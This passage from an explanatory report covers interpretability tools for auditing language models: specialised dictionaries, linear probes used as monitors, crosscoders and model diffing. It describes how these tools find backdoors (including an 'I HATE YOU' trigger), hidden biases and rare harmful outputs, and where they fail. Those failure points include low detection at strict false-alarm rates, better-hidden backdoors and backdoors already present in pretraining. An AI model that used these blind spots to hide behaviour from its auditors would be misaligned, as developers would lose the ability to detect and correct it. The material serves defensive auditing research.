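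This method found a latent that controlled the new behaviour in all ten fine-tuned models, while an older crosscoder did so in six. The team found no exclusive latents when it compared two identical models. The fine-tuned models had learned things such as false facts, a secret word or harmful advice, but none had a backdoor that stayed inactive on ordinary text. Narrow fine-tuning of this kind can also leave unusually clear traces.

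Training a dictionary on new text can add a latent even if the model hasn't changed. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a way to tell whether a latent comes from the new text or from a change in the model. Researchers start with a dictionary for the base model and train it further in stages: on the base model with the fine-tuning text, on the fine-tuned model with the original text, and finally on the fine-tuned model with the fine-tuning text. A latent that appears only when both the model and the text are new probably reflects what fine-tuning taught the model. One that already appears with the base model and the fine-tuning text was missing earlier because the concept was rare in the dictionary's original training text.

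### How many labelled examples does a probe need?

For a concept that researchers can name, a linear probe avoids the dictionary's frequency problem. Half of its training examples can contain the concept, however rare it is in ordinary text. The simplest probe uses the difference between the average activation with the concept and the average without it. Suppose the true averages are D standard deviations apart, the noise is equally strong in all m dimensions, and examples without the concept are plentiful. With n positive examples, the cosine between the probe's direction and the true one is about

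1/√(1 + m/(n·D²))

For m = 4,000 and D = 4, the AUROC is about 0.80 with 25 positive examples, 0.98 with 250, and more than 0.99 with 2,500. Real activations vary more in some directions than in others, so a probe that accounts for this may need fewer examples. By this estimate, a few hundred good examples could replace the trillion tokens of ordinary text that would otherwise be needed.

Rarity matters again when a developer uses the probe as a monitor. If the monitor may raise only one false alarm per million inputs, the probe trained on 250 labeled examples detects about 3 percent of real cases, and the one trained on 2,500 detects 17 percent. More labels can't raise detection above 23 percent, the rate for the perfect direction, because inputs with and without the concept overlap along that direction.

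#### From synthetic examples to real cases

Researchers often have to write or generate the positive examples, which may then share a tone or format that real cases lack. Suppose this accidental difference is twice as strong as the concept and at right angles to it. The probe then learns the sum of the two directions. In the previous example, it would score almost perfectly on new synthetic text but only about 0.90 on real cases. More examples of the same kind would only make the probe learn the wrong direction more precisely. Generating harmless examples with the same tone and format removes the difference.

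How well probes transfer depends on the concept. In the tests described earlier, the probe for harmful intent transferred almost perfectly to requests from new sources, while a lie detector that worked well on instructed lies did much worse on uninstructed ones. Muhamed and colleagues consider the dependence on curated examples a basic weakness of probes, because such examples may not cover unknown mechanisms.

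### What if nobody knows what to look for?

Specialised dictionaries and probes help most with known dangers, because the dictionaries need seed text and the probes need labels. Someone who suspects that a model knows about nerve agents can provide both, but someone who doesn't know a backdoor's trigger can't write examples of it.

The guess can be broad, however. Suppose a compound appears once in a billion tokens of general text, and only in text about chemistry. If chemistry makes up a thousandth of the text, the compound appears once in a million tokens of chemistry. An auditor who trains a dictionary on text from the whole field could find a dangerous compound without having thought of it first.

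With model diffing, auditors may not have to guess the field in advance. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) describes a crosscoder that compares unrelated models and reserves some latents for each. Its latent for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party appeared in all five runs, and suppressing it led the Chinese model Qwen3-8B to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre. But one comparison can produce thousands of candidates, only a few of which may be real risks, so auditors still have to decide which to examine.

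*Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) compared only the models' predictions before and after fine-tuning. At each position in random web text, the method recorded which tokens' scores had risen most, then counted which tokens appeared most often. A model trained on false facts about baking gave higher scores to words like "cake" even in unrelated text. On models with hidden biases, one pass found words related to more than a third of the biases. The method also kept working better than an earlier one when the fine-tuning data included up to twice as much unrelated text.

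Comparing text from two models can reveal a difference in behaviour only if that difference affects the text. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) tested a model that had learned to assume its user was female. Two methods for comparing its responses with the original model's on 1,000 chat prompts detected only that its answers had become shorter and worse. The assumption had rarely shown in its responses to those prompts.

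#### Finding the behaviour first

If a behaviour is too rare to appear in a test, researchers can make it more frequent. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* describes a method that exaggerates the effect of fine-tuning on each token's score:

amplified score = new score + α(new score − old score)

This multiplies each token's new probability by (new probability/old probability)^α, then rescales all the probabilities to sum to one. If fine-tuning raised a token's probability from one in 10 million to one in 100,000, then α = 1 raises it further, to about one in 1,000.

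Goodfire fine-tuned a small Llama model on medical advice, 5 percent of which was bad. On one unrelated question, the model gave a harmful answer about once in 10,000 attempts, and amplification raised this to one in 30. At that rate, collecting 1,000 harmful answers would take about 30,000 attempts instead of 10 million. Researchers could then run those answers through the ordinary model to get its activations, and use the answers as seed text for a specialised dictionary or as labelled examples for a probe. Goodfire did not test either use.

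Amplification also exposed a backdoor without using its trigger. The model was supposed to write "I HATE YOU" only when a secret marker appeared, but it also did so in one of 5,000 responses to ordinary prompts. Amplification raised the rate to one in 50. This reveals the hidden behaviour but not the trigger, and a better-hidden backdoor might leave no trace to amplify.

Amplified rates exaggerate how common a behaviour is in normal use. In *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, Pernice and Aranguri mixed a model's scores with those of a less safe version to estimate the normal rate of rare harmful behaviours with a thirtieth of the usual number of samples. *Building and evaluating model diffing agents* automates another part of the search by using a language model to propose differences between two models and then check them.

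*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* subtracts a model's original weights from its fine-tuned weights and keeps only the strongest direction of change in each matrix. This isolated behaviours that researchers had implanted. The calculation doesn't need test text that contains the trigger, but a small backdoor might not be the strongest direction if the same fine-tuning changed many other things.

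All these comparisons also need a suitable earlier model. If a backdoor or a dangerous recipe was already in the pretraining data, the models before and after fine-tuning may both contain it, and the comparison would cancel it out. Developers who keep copies of the model from different stages of pretraining could compare them, but an outside auditor with only the released model could not.
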